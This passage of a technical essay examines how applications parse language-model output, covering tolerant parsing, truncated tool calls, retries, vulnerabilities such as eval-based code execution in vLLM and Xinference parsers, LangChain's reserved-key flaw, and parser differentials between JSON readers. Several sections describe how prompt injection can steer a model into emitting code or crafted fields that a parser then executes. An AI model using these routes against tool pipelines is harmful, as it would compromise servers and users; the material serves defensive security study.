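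A better cost function can rule out the zero and always prefer to delete the comma. The result is then predictable, but the parser's author chose that preference, and it may be wrong for this document. Another library may also choose differently. A narrower schema sometimes helps. Requiring the amount to be an integer rules out 1.500, but it doesn't help with "2,000", because JSON Schema counts 2.000 as an integer.

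If the application rejects the text, it can request a number without separators from the model, which still has the invoice in its prompt. But strict parsing doesn't solve every case. In a field that holds a list of amounts, `[1,500]` is valid JSON for the two numbers 1 and 500, so a strict parser accepts it.

### BAML's benchmark and newer results

Gupta compared Schema-Aligned Parsing with two alternatives on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. The first alternative was the model vendors' own function calling. In the second, the model wrote a call in Python syntax and a Python parser read it. Each model answered 1,000 questions.

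| Model | Function calling | Python parser | Schema-Aligned Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87.5% | 75.8% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 82.1% | 93% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 51.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57.3% | 82.6% | 91.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.1% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (small) | not tested | 60.9% | 76.8% |

These are a vendor's results for its own product, on models from 2024 or earlier. BAML also describes the schema to the model in its own compact notation, so some of the gain may come from the prompt rather than the parser. GPT-4o mini scores 19.8%, far below the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which suggests a problem with the test setup. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the advantage over the Python parser is six questions in a thousand, which could easily be chance. The table does not include constrained decoding.

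Newer tests of constrained decoding on the same leaderboard don't include BAML, so they allow only an indirect comparison. *XGrammar-2* (2026) reports that constraints raised the share of correct calls from 59.5% to 80.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 45.6% to 86.4% for the 70B model. The 8B model's 80.9% is close to BAML's 76.8%, although the benchmark versions may differ. These are again a developer's own figures, since the paper comes from the developers of a constrained decoding engine.

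The gain disappears when a model already writes valid calls. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the Llama and Mistral models produced the right format every time, and constraining them changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. A tolerant parser would also have had nothing to repair. Where constrained decoding is available, it removes most of the need for repair, though researchers disagree about whether it lowers answer quality.

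Current hosted models still make format errors when the schema appears only in the prompt. Verma collected 3,997 attempts from nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 and validated them with Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. Of these, 1,126 failed. The most common fault, with 681 cases, was a Markdown fence, the line of three backticks that marks a block of code. Removing the fence is one of the safest repairs, but only 48% of the fenced outputs passed afterward. Most of those that still failed had a field that broke a length limit. Removing fences would make about 327 outputs valid, or 29% of all failures. The failure rate depends on Verma's schemas, but the results show that an output a strict parser rejects for one fault may also have others.

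An answer that a tolerant parser can read may still be wrong. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) tested a model that had to label claims true or false in JSON. The strict parser rejected 58.3% of the outputs, mostly because the model had added an explanation. A relaxed parser, which took the first label anywhere in the response, cut that to 1.9%. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 72.6% on negated claims whose correct label had changed from true to false. But on claims whose label stayed true, average accuracy fell from 79.1% to 71.5%, because strict parsing had been accidentally filtering out wrong answers. An application that switches to a tolerant parser should therefore measure the accuracy of the recovered answers separately.

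### Messages that stop early

Many applications stream a model's output so that users don't have to wait for the end. Before an application can display an unfinished object, its parser has to supply the missing quotation marks and brackets, which is one of the repairs BAML makes. This does little harm on a screen, since the next tokens soon replace the provisional value.

Acting on an unfinished object is much riskier. Suppose a model is asking a file tool to delete the folder "reports/2025/drafts", and the output stops early:

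```
{"action": "delete", "folder": "reports/2025
```

If a model's output is cut off partway through a folder path, a parser that adds the missing quotation mark and brace can produce a valid request to delete a year of reports. Every field has the right type, and the folder exists. The output can also end before a field that would have limited the deletion to files older than a month. If the schema makes that field optional, nothing in the repaired object shows that it is missing.

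A strict JSON parser rejects a truncated object without any special check, because the object is incomplete until its final closing brace. Automatically adding missing brackets removes this protection. Some formats don't offer it at all. If the output is a bare number, 1500 can be cut to 15 and still be valid, and a truncated shell command may still run.

Constrained decoding alone doesn't prevent truncation, because the model can reach its token limit in the middle of an object. *TruncProof* (2026) presents a method that estimates, at each step, the minimum number of tokens needed to finish the JSON, and steers the model to finish within the limit. The output is then always valid, but the model may have shortened a value or left out an item to make it fit, so validity no longer proves that the answer is complete. An application should therefore also check the stop reason that most model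 services return, and not act on the output if the model ran out of tokens.

### Rejecting and asking again

Rejecting malformed input was disruptive on the early Internet. If a program rejected a malformed datagram, the sender would probably send the same thing again, and only the sender's programmer could fix the fault. A language model can respond to an error message with a new answer within seconds, which removes much of the original reason for tolerating malformed input.

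*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the open model gpt-oss-120b sometimes merged a formatting marker with the name of a tool. The agent software rejected one such call because no tool had that name, and the model retried without the error. A tolerant parser could have guessed the intended name, probably correctly, but the retry made the guess unnecessary.

Gupta objects that retries add unlimited delay and cost, and that asking a model to remove a trailing comma is wasteful. Verma's pipeline had three steps, so it needed at least three calls, and it allowed up to three retries per step. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 calls per run and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96. Limiting retries keeps the cost finite, but it's still considerable for the weaker model.

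The model also needs to know what to fix. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), two models played 15 games with up to four calls each. Given the raw error messages, Qwen succeeded in 4 games and Llama in 2. When the software returned the errors as labelled fields, Qwen succeeded in 11 and Llama in 9. Further calls with raw messages didn't help. In another test with Qwen, ordinary prose containing the same repair information did nearly as well as labelled fields, so the content of the message probably matters more than its format. For the fenced outputs in Verma's study, the parser reported the fence but not the overlong field inside it, so a model that fixed only the reported fault would fail again.

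Some failures recur on every retry. In *STEMGym* (2026), GPT-5 mini, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, returned empty or truncated answers, and neither retries nor a more tolerant parser recovered them. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) describes an agent whose long shell command was cut off at the token limit and reached the tool as an empty string. The tool replied only that the command was empty, and the model repeated the same call for about 16 turns, until the server rejected the whole conversation. A retry after truncation should raise the limit or ask for a shorter answer, and the error message should mention the truncation.

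Retrying until the output passes also favours answers that satisfy the validator, whether or not they're true. If the application requires a location that the user never gave, the model may invent one, so the schema should offer a way to report missing information. An error message that quotes the rejected output can also put hostile text back into the prompt. A retry is safe only if the first attempt had no effect. If a consumer sends a payment before finding that a later field is invalid, the corrected call may send it again, which is another reason to finish validation before acting.

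Finally, the developer has to decide what the software does when the retries run out. The simulation code in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) tries up to ten times by default and can then record the choice "GREEN" on the agent's behalf. The researchers saw no such parsing failures with their main model, so the default didn't affect those results. In an application that approves loans or deletes files, it's better to report the failure, because a default like this would make the software act on a decision that nobody made.

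### When tolerance is defensible

Tolerance is easiest to defend when the specification defines it. Thomson and Schinazi distinguish a protocol that relies on each receiver's guesses from one that permits several forms and defines exactly how to handle errors. They cite BGP, which Internet providers use to exchange routes. Its original standard required a router to reset the connection after any invalid update, but many routers reacted less drastically, and a later standard replaced the rule with precise actions for different errors. A developer can do the same for model output by writing the grammar to allow an optional Markdown fence around the object. The parser then accepts more texts and still gives each one a single meaning.

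If a parser repairs output that its grammar rejects, the repair should at least have only one possible result. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), which studies models playing a game of hiding and seeking, the parser could recover a move from malformed JSON only if the text contained a single complete field for the final action. The study counted these repairs, and one model needed 24 in 5,000 decisions. At that rate a person can read every repaired output, and a sudden increase would show that the model had changed.

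How much a parser should tolerate can also depend on what happens to its output. *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026) uses a model to suggest facts and substitutions to an automated reasoning program. If a reply is truncated, the parser keeps the longest part it can read. It then checks each suggestion separately against the declared symbols and types, and discards invalid ones without trying to correct them. Truncation therefore loses some suggestions but doesn't change the others. In the folder request, by contrast, the missing text would have changed the meaning of what came before it.

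When a person will read the output, hiding text may be worse than displaying it badly. *HYVE* (2026), a system that prepares machine data for models, uses a separate field to keep anything its parser can't recover, so that a repair doesn't silently delete it. *Postel's Law for AI-Written Documents* applies the same idea to a daily plan that an AI assistant writes and a console displays. At first about 15% of the headings matched no known section. After the developer added synonyms, the share fell to 5.6%, and the console showed the sections that still didn't match as ordinary text.

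But the more tolerant matching also classified the heading "No decisions needed" as a list of decisions. In a plan, the reader sees the mistake and ignores it. The developer doesn't apply the same tolerance to actions. Recognising a section of drafts doesn't authorise the console to send them, and the recipient, the exact text and the user's approval all need strict checks.

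## Flaws in the code that parses model output

Another program has often parsed a tool call before the application can check it. Many applications get model output from an inference server, which runs the model and answers requests over a network. When the model writes a tool call, the server finds it in the generated text and returns the function's name and arguments as a separate object. Researchers have found serious flaws in this parsing code and in the frameworks that later save and reload model output.

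### From generated text to a tool call

Each family of models learns its own way of writing calls in training, so a server needs many parsers. The guide vLLM's *Tool Calling* lists more than twenty for vLLM, a popular open-source inference server. Most of them work in three steps. The parser looks for markers that show where a call begins and ends, extracts the function's name and the text of each argument, and converts each argument to the right type, such as the character "3" to the number 3. Three common formats differ in how much they leave to the parser:

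| Format | Example | Where a text value ends | What determines a value's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON between two tags | Hermes | At the closing quotation mark | JSON notation |
| A pair of tags around each value | Qwen3-Coder | At the closing tag | The tool's schema |
| A list of calls in Python syntax | Llama 4 | At the closing quotation mark | Python notation |

The first step is difficult because developers haven't agreed on which tokens should start and end a call. According to the vLLM guide, Llama 3.2 writes no such tokens, so its parser can't handle an output that mixes text and calls. The parser for Salesforce's xLAM models accepts several styles, including JSON in a Markdown code block. But models also use code blocks to show examples, so the parser might mistake a JSON example for a call. Streaming makes this step harder because part of a marker may arrive before the rest. The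 Hermes parser in EasyDeL, an open-source library, holds tokens back until it can tell where the boundary is.

The second step can fail when a value contains the text that marks its end. JSON puts a backslash before a quotation mark inside a string, so the parser doesn't end the string there. The Qwen3-Coder format, as EasyDeL describes it, puts plain text between tags. If a coding assistant uses this format to save a tutorial about tool calls, and the tutorial contains the closing tag, a parser that stops at the first closing tag will cut off the rest of the tutorial.

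Type conversion can corrupt even short values. If the weather tool receives the Boston postcode 02134 as plain text, the parser should keep it as text, because converting it to a number drops the leading zero. The schema normally specifies the type, but JSON Schema lets a developer omit it, and the parser then needs another rule.

### Python's eval in a parser

vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder had a dangerous rule for values of undeclared or unrecognised type. It passed them to eval, a Python function that runs a piece of text as code and returns the result. This turns the text "[1, 2]" into a list, but it can also delete files or start other programs. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, any logged-in user who got the model to write code as an argument could run that code on the server. The flaw has the catalogue number CVE-2025-9141.

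The server was exposed only if its operator had enabled tool calling and selected this parser, and if the value's type was missing or unknown. A logged-in attacker could meet the last condition by omitting the type from the tool definitions, which are part of the request to vLLM. An outsider would have had to find a legitimate application that left a type out, then use prompt injection to put code in that argument.

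In the taxonomy of Momot and colleagues, this is non-minimalist input handling. The parser only needed to read numbers, strings and lists, which requires at most a stack, but eval gave it the power of a general-purpose programming language. This is also a forwarding flaw inside a parser, because Python's interpreter correctly ran code it should never have received. Vulnerability catalogues list it as unsafe deserialisation. Deserialisation turns stored or transmitted text back into a program's data and objects, and it is unsafe if the text can determine which code runs during the conversion.

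The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a high severity rating. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* explains that it wasn't rated critical because an attacker needs a valid login. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, vLLM's developers added the parser in July 2025 and released a fix on August 20, the day the flaw became public. Version 0.10.1.1 contains the fix.

A year later, researchers reported nearly the same mistake in Xinference, another inference server. Hatagale (2026) explains in *CVE-2026-61539* that Xinference's Llama 3 parser passed the model's entire output to eval. The developers had called eval with an empty set of variables, but this doesn't isolate the code it runs. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-61539* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Much of the difference from vLLM's 8.8 arises because Xinference accepts requests without a login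 by default, so the score is a poor guide to how badly the parser was written.

Xinference 2.7.0 replaced eval with functions that read only literal data, such as Python's JSON parser. These functions recognise a language of about the right size and can't run code. They don't check the result against the tool's schema, so the application still has to do that.

### A regular expression that ran for five minutes

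vLLM's parser for calls in Python syntax had a processing flaw, meaning a bug in the code that reads the input. It used a long regular expression, with repetitions inside other repetitions, to detect whether an output contained calls. Python's regular expression engine works by backtracking: it tries one way of matching the text to the pattern, and if that fails, it goes back and tries another.

Nested repetition can make the number of attempts enormous. For example, a pattern that matches one or more groups of one or more letters can divide a run of n letters in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, which is 8 ways for four letters and more than 500 million for thirty. If the text matches, the engine usually finds a match quickly, but if one wrong character at the end prevents a match, the engine may try every division before failing.

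The advisory for this flaw, OSV's *GHSA-w6q7-j642-7c25* (2025), reports how long vLLM's pattern took to reject specially constructed strings:

| Length (characters) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 38 | 0.001 |
| 54 | 0.025 |
| 70 | 0.52 |
| 86 | 13.3 |
| 102 | 319 |

Every 16 extra characters multiplied the time by 21 to 26. At that rate, a string of 118 characters would take about two hours, and one of 134 would take about two days. The server may also keep the request's share of graphics memory while it waits, which slows other users. The flaw, CVE-2025-48887, scored 6.5 (medium) because an attacker could stop the service but not read or change data.

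The problem may occur without an attacker. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, list repeated substrings among the typical signs of faulty model output, and a model that keeps starting the same call could produce a long string that almost matches. However, the advisory describes only deliberately crafted strings.

This is again non-minimalist input handling. The pattern describes a regular language, which a simpler engine could check in a single pass, in time proportional to the length of the text, so the backtracking engine did far more work than necessary. A regular expression also describes these calls poorly, because their arguments can contain nested lists.

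vLLM 0.9.0 changed the pattern so that the time grows with the square of the length instead of exponentially. The advisory warns that the new pattern may still cause problems. But doubling the length now only quadruples the time, so a limit on length can keep the cost under control. With the old pattern, the limit would have had to be about 80 characters to keep the worst case under ten seconds, and the vLLM guide's own example, which requests the weather in two cities, has 100. Runaway patterns came up again in August 2026, when INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026) described one that a caller could supply to a vLLM engine for constrained decoding.

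### LangChain's reserved key

LangChain is a framework for building applications around models. It saves its objects, such as messages and prompt templates, as JSON dictionaries (sets of named fields). It adds the reserved key "lc" to distinguish these dictionaries from ordinary data. When LangChain loads a dictionary with this key, it rebuilds the object.

This is in-band signalling, in which control signals travel through the same channel as the data. Older telephone networks controlled calls with audible tones on the line, and callers learned to play the tones themselves. In LangChain's case the signal is also an overloaded field, one that serves two purposes. An ordinary dictionary may contain any key, so "lc" could be either data or a command. Such reuse can be harmless, as in Momot and colleagues' example of a message whose second part holds either a time or a count, because the first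 part always indicates which one follows.

A framework that saves and reloads data should get back what it saved. If E is the function that writes a value as text and D is the function that reads it, then

D(E(x)) = x, for every value x

LangChain's writing functions broke this rule. They copied ordinary dictionaries unchanged, even those with the reserved key, so a dictionary of the right shape produced the same text as a real object, and the reading function could not tell them apart. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher found the flaw, says it went unnoticed for two and a half years, partly because auditors tend to examine the reading code and the mistake was a missing step in the writing code.

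According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), attackers would most commonly exploit the extra fields of a model's response. A prompt injection can influence what the model puts in those fields, and LangChain might save and reload them while streaming events to the application. The text is valid JSON, so a JSON parser alone wouldn't catch the problem. An object rebuilt from them could fetch passwords and access keys from the server's environment variables, and some classes of object contacted a network address as soon as LangChain created them. Cyata suspected that an attacker could also run code but had not found a direct way.

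The OSV entry rates the Python flaw, CVE-2025-68664, at 9.3 (critical). Ratings of the same flaw by NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, work out to 8.2. The two assessments differ on whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component. The JavaScript version of LangChain lacked the same step, and OSV's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) rates that flaw at 8.6 (high).

LangChain fixed the Python flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. The writing functions now escape an ordinary dictionary that contains the reserved key by wrapping it in another dictionary, so that the reading functions treat the contents as data. By default, the reading functions now rebuild only a short list of object types, don't fetch secrets from the environment, and refuse a kind of template that can run code. These defaults limit the damage if the escaping fails.

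GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026), published in May with a severity score of 8.2, describes a gap in one check that let some hostile dictionaries avoid the escaping. Some older parts of LangChain also allowed far more object types than they needed. The advisory adds that applications are unlikely to be exposed if they reduce incoming data to a fixed schema before LangChain receives it, which is the LangSec rule. A cleaner design would avoid escaping by storing every value with a separate label, "data" or "object", that only the framework can write. Momot and colleagues similarly recommend adding a new field over giving an existing one a special value.

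A list of permitted types is also safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it excludes types that the developers didn't think of. In July 2026, CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, described six flaws in the inference server SGLang. One allowed attackers to run code because SGLang's list of forbidden object types was incomplete. A list of permitted types can still be too broad, as LangChain's was.

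### Tool-call markers and special tokens

Tool-call markers are also in-band signals if the parser searches for them in ordinary text. Suppose a user asks how Hermes models call tools, and the model answers with an example between the usual tags. A parser that searches the text for those tags will treat the example as a real call. The same could happen when a programmer asks an assistant to explain the parser's source code.

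Some models mark calls with special tokens instead. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, and a special token has a number reserved for control. If the model only wants to quote the marker, it can spell out the same characters with several ordinary tokens. Let s be the special token, w the sequence of ordinary tokens, and d the function that turns tokens into text. Then

s ≠ w, but d(s) = d(w)

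A parser can distinguish a call from a quotation of one only if it reads token numbers as well as the decoded text. The parser plugin interface in the vLLM guide provides both while an answer is streaming, but only the text once the answer is complete. A parser written for that interface can therefore make the distinction only during streaming.

Whether a marker is one token or several depends on the model's vocabulary, so developers can't assume that every marker is a special token. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)* lists XML tags for some models and special Unicode characters for others. Special tokens can also mark the ends of values. NVIDIA notes that Gemma 4 uses its own string delimiters instead of JSON's quotation marks. If each delimiter is a single reserved token, a value can contain any ordinary text without ending early.

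Token-level markers work only if ordinary text can't become a special token when the input is tokenized. Corgea's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* describes a flaw, CVE-2026-44222, in how vLLM handled models that also accept images and video. If a user typed the characters of an image placeholder, vLLM treated them as a real placeholder and looked for an image that didn't exist. One text request could crash the worker process. The server should have encoded the user's text as ordinary tokens, whatever characters it contained, and checked that each placeholder came with an image.

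A special token proves only that the model wrote the call, so the application still has to decide whether to allow it.

Some applications can avoid markers entirely. In vLLM, a request can name the function the model has to call. The server then restricts the whole output to that function's arguments, so no marker is needed to show where the call begins. This suits a program that always needs a weather request, but not an assistant that has to choose between calling a tool and answering in plain text. When the model makes that choice, vLLM constrains the arguments only if the developer has turned on strict mode for at least one tool and the parser supports it. Otherwise, it extracts calls from raw text.

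### How common such flaws are

These advisories show that old kinds of flaw have returned in code that handles model output, but not how common they are, because nobody has counted the parsers that researchers examined without finding a flaw. The number of reports also depends on who is searching for flaws. Hatagale credits the Xinference discovery to a team at Tencent that uses an automated system to find vulnerabilities, and more such systems could increase the number of reports even if parsers were improving.

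The advisories are difficult to count. CIRCL's *GHSA-79J6-G2M3-JGFW* (2025) dates the Qwen3-Coder flaw to August 2025, but OSV's entry for it is from July 2026, so a careless count would include it twice and inflate the total for 2026. The catalogues also put the same parser flaw in different categories, listing vLLM's use of eval as unsafe deserialisation and Xinference's as code injection. Momot and colleagues complained in 2016 that such categories describe a flaw's effects more than its cause.

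Copying code can spread one programmer's mistake to several products. NVIDIA's developers copied their Qwen3-Coder parser from vLLM, according to NVIDIA's documentation page *core.tokenizers.text.parsers.qwen3_coder_tool_parser*. The page doesn't indicate whether the copied version used eval.

Larger studies don't supply the missing rate. Liu and colleagues classified 929 bugs from random samples of bug reports for five inference engines. Their data end in December 2024, before the Qwen3-Coder parser existed, and cover bugs of every kind, most of them unrelated to security. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, tested vLLM and SGLang by automatically varying the timing and content of many overlapping requests. They found 15 potential vulnerabilities, including one that let data from one user's request corrupt another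 user's answer. Each request was valid on its own, so a recogniser would have accepted them all. The researchers designed their tool to find problems with overlapping requests, so their results are little help in estimating how often parsers fail.

Their results show how incomplete the public catalogue can be. Developers had confirmed 10 of the 15 vulnerabilities, but only two had CVE numbers when the paper appeared, with other requests pending. Repeating the OpenSSL survey for vLLM, by classifying every advisory from a fixed period, would show what share of its reported vulnerabilities come from parsing model output, but not how many of its parsers are flawed. To learn that, testers would have to examine all of vLLM's tool-call parsers with equal effort and report even those in which they found nothing.

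## When two parsers read the same output differently

Testers could have found the flaws in vLLM, Xinference and LangChain by examining one product at a time. A parser differential, in which two programs give the same string different meanings, is harder to find because neither program needs to have a bug. If P₁ and P₂ are two parsers, a differential is any string w for which

P₁(w) ≠ P₂(w)

where rejecting the string also counts as a result. Suppose one travel program reads the date 03/04 as 3 April and another reads it as 4 March. Each follows a common convention, and the traveller has a problem only if one program books the flight and the other books the hotel.

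The usual tests cover one program at a time. Kallus, Smith and Utley (2023), in *dippy gram*, point out that fuzzing (testing a program with large numbers of generated inputs) is good at finding bugs that cause crashes or memory errors, but not other bugs. Two parsers that disagree may both finish normally, so fuzzing either one can miss the disagreement.

### Certificates and Android packages

In 2009 Dan Kaminsky, Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson demonstrated more than 20 differentials between libraries that handle X.509 certificates, the files used to verify a website's identity. A certificate authority checks that an applicant controls the name in the certificate and then signs it. The visitor's browser later reads the name again, often with a different library. Ali and Smith explain in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* that some of the cases involved a null character,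 a zero byte that some programs treat as the end of a text. The authority's software read the whole name, which ended in a domain the applicant owned. The browser stopped at the null character and read only the first part, which could be the name of a bank.

The Android Master Key flaws affected app installation. An Android package is a ZIP archive, and the ZIP format allows two files with the same name without specifying which one counts. Android used a Java parser to check the package's signature and a C++ parser to extract the files. When two files shared a name, the Java parser's table kept the later one, while the C++ parser's table returned the first. Android could therefore check one file and install the other, even though either table is a reasonable way to store files.

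Another Master Key flaw came from an ordinary bug. The signature checker read a length as a signed number, so a very large length became negative and the checker looked for the data in the wrong place. Correcting the checker was enough to fix it. With the duplicate files, neither program was clearly at fault, since changing either one would have made the two agree. According to Momot and colleagues, Android eventually used the same parser for both jobs as part of the fix.

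### What theory can decide

LangSec recommends that input languages be no more complex than deterministic context-free, mainly because no algorithm can decide, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether they accept the same strings. A program could test every possible string against both grammars, shortest first. If the grammars differ, it will eventually find a string that only one of them accepts. If they agree, it will run forever, and no other program can avoid this in every case. For deterministic context-free languages, a procedure that always gives an answer has been known since 1997.

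But two grammars can accept the same strings and still give them different structures. Here are two grammars for subtraction, where n stands for any single digit:

```
Left:   expr → expr "-" n | n
Right:  expr → n "-" expr | n
```

Both grammars accept exactly the same strings, digits separated by minus signs, so comparing their languages would find no difference. But the left-associative grammar reads "8-3-2" as (8-3)-2, which is 3, and the right-associative one reads it as 8-(3-2), which is 7.

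Ali and Smith therefore argue that security depends on strong equivalence, which requires two grammars to accept the same strings and give each string the same structure. Although this property is stricter, it is easier to decide. A result from 1968 covers all context-free grammars, including nondeterministic ones. The method puts brackets around the right-hand side of every rule, so that A → w becomes A → [w] and each generated string shows its structure. For the subtraction example, the left grammar generates [[[8]-3]-2] and the right one generates [8-[3-[2]]]. The original grammars are strongly equivalent exactly when their bracketed versions generate the same strings. Bracketed grammars are always deterministic, so the comparison always ends.

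This test can also be too strict. If a developer splits one rule into two to make a grammar more readable, the brackets change even though every string still means the same thing.

### Why deployed parsers still disagree

These procedures compare grammars, but most deployed parsers are ordinary code that nobody derived from a grammar. Ali and Smith found one that searched its input with grep, a command-line search tool. To compare such parsers, someone would first have to work out each grammar from the code, and Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for confirming that the grammar is correct. Momot and colleagues, who recommend the deterministic ceiling, concede that developers can hardly verify their parsers with the existing procedure. They suggest generating parsers from a grammar instead, so that both programs at least start from the same one.

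Even an accurate grammar for a format wouldn't show how parsers treat invalid input. In 2022 a researcher found that two XML parsers in Zoom's chat system accepted the same malformed character. One read it as a single three-byte character and the other as three separate characters, so the recipient's program could parse two messages where the server had parsed one.

Two programs can also build the same structure and act on it differently. GitLab, a service for hosting code, had a front server that passed web requests to a back end. A request could include a header specifying a different request type, which the back end applied but the front server ignored. Ali and Smith conclude that the Chomsky hierarchy isn't enough for such cases because it describes only syntax.

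### What the JSON standard leaves open

Two parsers can follow JSON's short grammar exactly and still return different values for the same text. Under the Internet standard for JSON, RFC 8259, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the names in an object "SHOULD be unique", which in IETF documents is a recommendation. If a name is repeated, the standard describes the receiving software's behaviour as unpredictable. Many parsers return only the last value, others report an error, and some return every pair. The standard also requires parsers to accept every text that fits the grammar, and the grammar allows repeated names, so a parser that rejects them for safety is arguably breaking the standard.

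Bray had noticed the problem years earlier. *JSON Lesson* (2013) compares three definitions of JSON then in use: one didn't mention repeated names, one recommended against them, and the third specified that the last value is used. Douglas Crockford, who wrote the first RFC for JSON, wanted to forbid repeated names but thought it was too late. In *JSON Duplicate Keys* (Crockford, 2013), he suggested that parsers should reject them, and that any parser that didn't must use the last value. The published standard describes what parsers do but doesn't include that rule.

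*duplicate names in json* notes that ECMA-404, a second standard for the same format, leaves how to handle duplicate names to each program or to the specification for a particular use. In October 2025 a reader reported the difference between the two standards as an error. The report was rejected the next day (RFC Editor, *RFC Errata*, 2025), so the recommendation stands.

Parsers can also disagree about numbers. The grammar allows any number of digits, but the standard lets each parser limit range and precision. Many parsers store numbers in a 64-bit floating-point format, and Bray expects such software to agree exactly only on integers between −(2⁵³ − 1) and 2⁵³ − 1. Given the order number 9007199254740993, which is 2⁵³ + 1, a parser of this kind returns 9007199254740992, while a parser that supports larger integers returns the number unchanged. Two programs that use these different parsers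 may then look up different customers' orders.

Bishop Fox's *An Exploration of JSON Interoperability Vulnerabilities* (2021) compared 49 parsers for languages including Python, Java and Go. Seven kept the first value when a name was repeated. Thirteen accepted comments, which standard JSON doesn't allow, without implementing an extended format that does. Given a 96-digit number, some parsers returned it unchanged, others rounded it, one returned zero and another returned the largest signed 64-bit integer. Every language had at least one parser with potentially risky behaviour. Standard-library parsers tended to follow the specification most closely, but many developers choose faster ones.

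Individual libraries may have changed since then, and the survey gave obscure parsers the same weight as popular ones, so seven out of 49 is a poor guide to how many applications keep the first value. The survey does help explain why the differences last. Apart from crashes, Bishop Fox considered these behaviours harmless in any single parser, so they didn't count as vulnerabilities that a maintainer would have to fix.

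### One order, two quantities

Suppose a shop's assistant takes orders in conversation. A customer asks for one lamp and then changes the order to ten. The model writes the quantity twice:

```
{"item": "lamp", "quantity": 1, "quantity": 10}
```

The application sends this text to two services, which use different JSON parsers. Each lamp costs $40.

| Service | Value it keeps | Quantity | What it does |
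|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | First | 1 | Charges $40 |
| Shipping | Last | 10 | Sends lamps worth $400 |

Both services check the order against a schema that requires a whole number from 1 to 10, and both checks pass. The usual schema validators can't detect the repeated field because they receive the object after parsing, when only one quantity is left. The services would also pass their own tests, and neither violates RFC 8259. If the shop investigates, billing's records will show an order for one lamp, so the staff may blame shipping.

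When the model makes this mistake by accident, sometimes the shop loses money and sometimes the customer does. An attacker would choose which one loses. Bishop Fox built a demonstration in which one service checked an order and forwarded the original text to a second service for payment. The second service read a quantity that the first had never checked, and the shop sent goods worth $700 for $300.

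### The parsers behind one model message

A tool call may pass through more than two parsers. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, list the components between a model and the tool it calls:

1. The model vendor's service or a local inference server finds the call in the generated text and turns it into an object.
2. A gateway may translate the object into another vendor's format.
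3. The client library parses the call for the application.
4. The agent framework looks up the tool and often checks the arguments against its schema.
5. A guard, which may be a program or a person, approves or refuses the call.
6. The executor decodes the arguments and runs the tool.

Some services return a tool call's arguments as a JSON document inside a JSON string, so a component that needs them has to parse twice. The tool may then put an argument in a database query or a shell command, where another interpreter reads it.

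A set of n readers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so these six components form 15. Most disagreements are harmless. A disagreement matters when one component relies on another having read the same call, as the executor relies on the guard. In November 2026, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz reported that components handling agents' tool calls disagree in this way and that some of the disagreements affect security.

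Models that judge proposed actions can also be inconsistent. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) found that four out of five specialised models changed their judgements considerably when the same action was written in a different form, while frontier models barely changed theirs.

### PickleFuzzer

When a format has no adequate standard, testers can still give several parsers the same input and look for differences, a method called differential testing. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) applied it to pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that a small virtual machine executes to rebuild an object, and malicious instructions can run any code. Developers still share many machine learning models as pickle files, so the hosting site Hugging Face scans them for dangerous instructions.

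Pickle has no official specification. Python comes with three implementations: a loader written in Python, a faster loader written in C, and a disassembler that lists the instructions without executing them. All the public scanners the researchers knew of rely on the disassembler. If the disassembler fails on a file that a loader accepts, the scanner may miss instructions that run when somebody loads the file.

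PickleFuzzer repeats three steps:

1. It generates a random program of up to 20 instructions, using a grammar that the researchers worked out from the three implementations. It also picks random settings, such as the character encoding.
2. It runs the program through all three implementations in identical environments. If the program tries to import other code, PickleFuzzer substitutes a harmless stand-in.
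3. It checks whether some implementations reported an error and others didn't. For the two loaders, it also compares the contents of their internal storage.

In a week, PickleFuzzer generated more than 42 million inputs on which the implementations disagreed. These inputs exposed 13 distinct discrepancies, all of which the program found in the first six minutes. A 12-hour run with larger inputs added one more. In 13 of the 14, at least one implementation reported an error and another didn't. In the remaining one, the C loader could return the values true and false where the Python loader returned 1 and 0. The C loader differed from the other two implementations in nine cases, the disassembler in four and the Python loader in one.

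Four of the discrepancies could get a malicious file past a scanner. In one, both loaders accepted hexadecimal integers, but the disassembler accepted only decimal ones and reported an error. The scanner displayed the error but listed no infected files in its summary. All four discrepancies caused an error in the disassembler, so refusing every file that the scanner can't parse would have blocked such files even before anyone fixed the disagreement.

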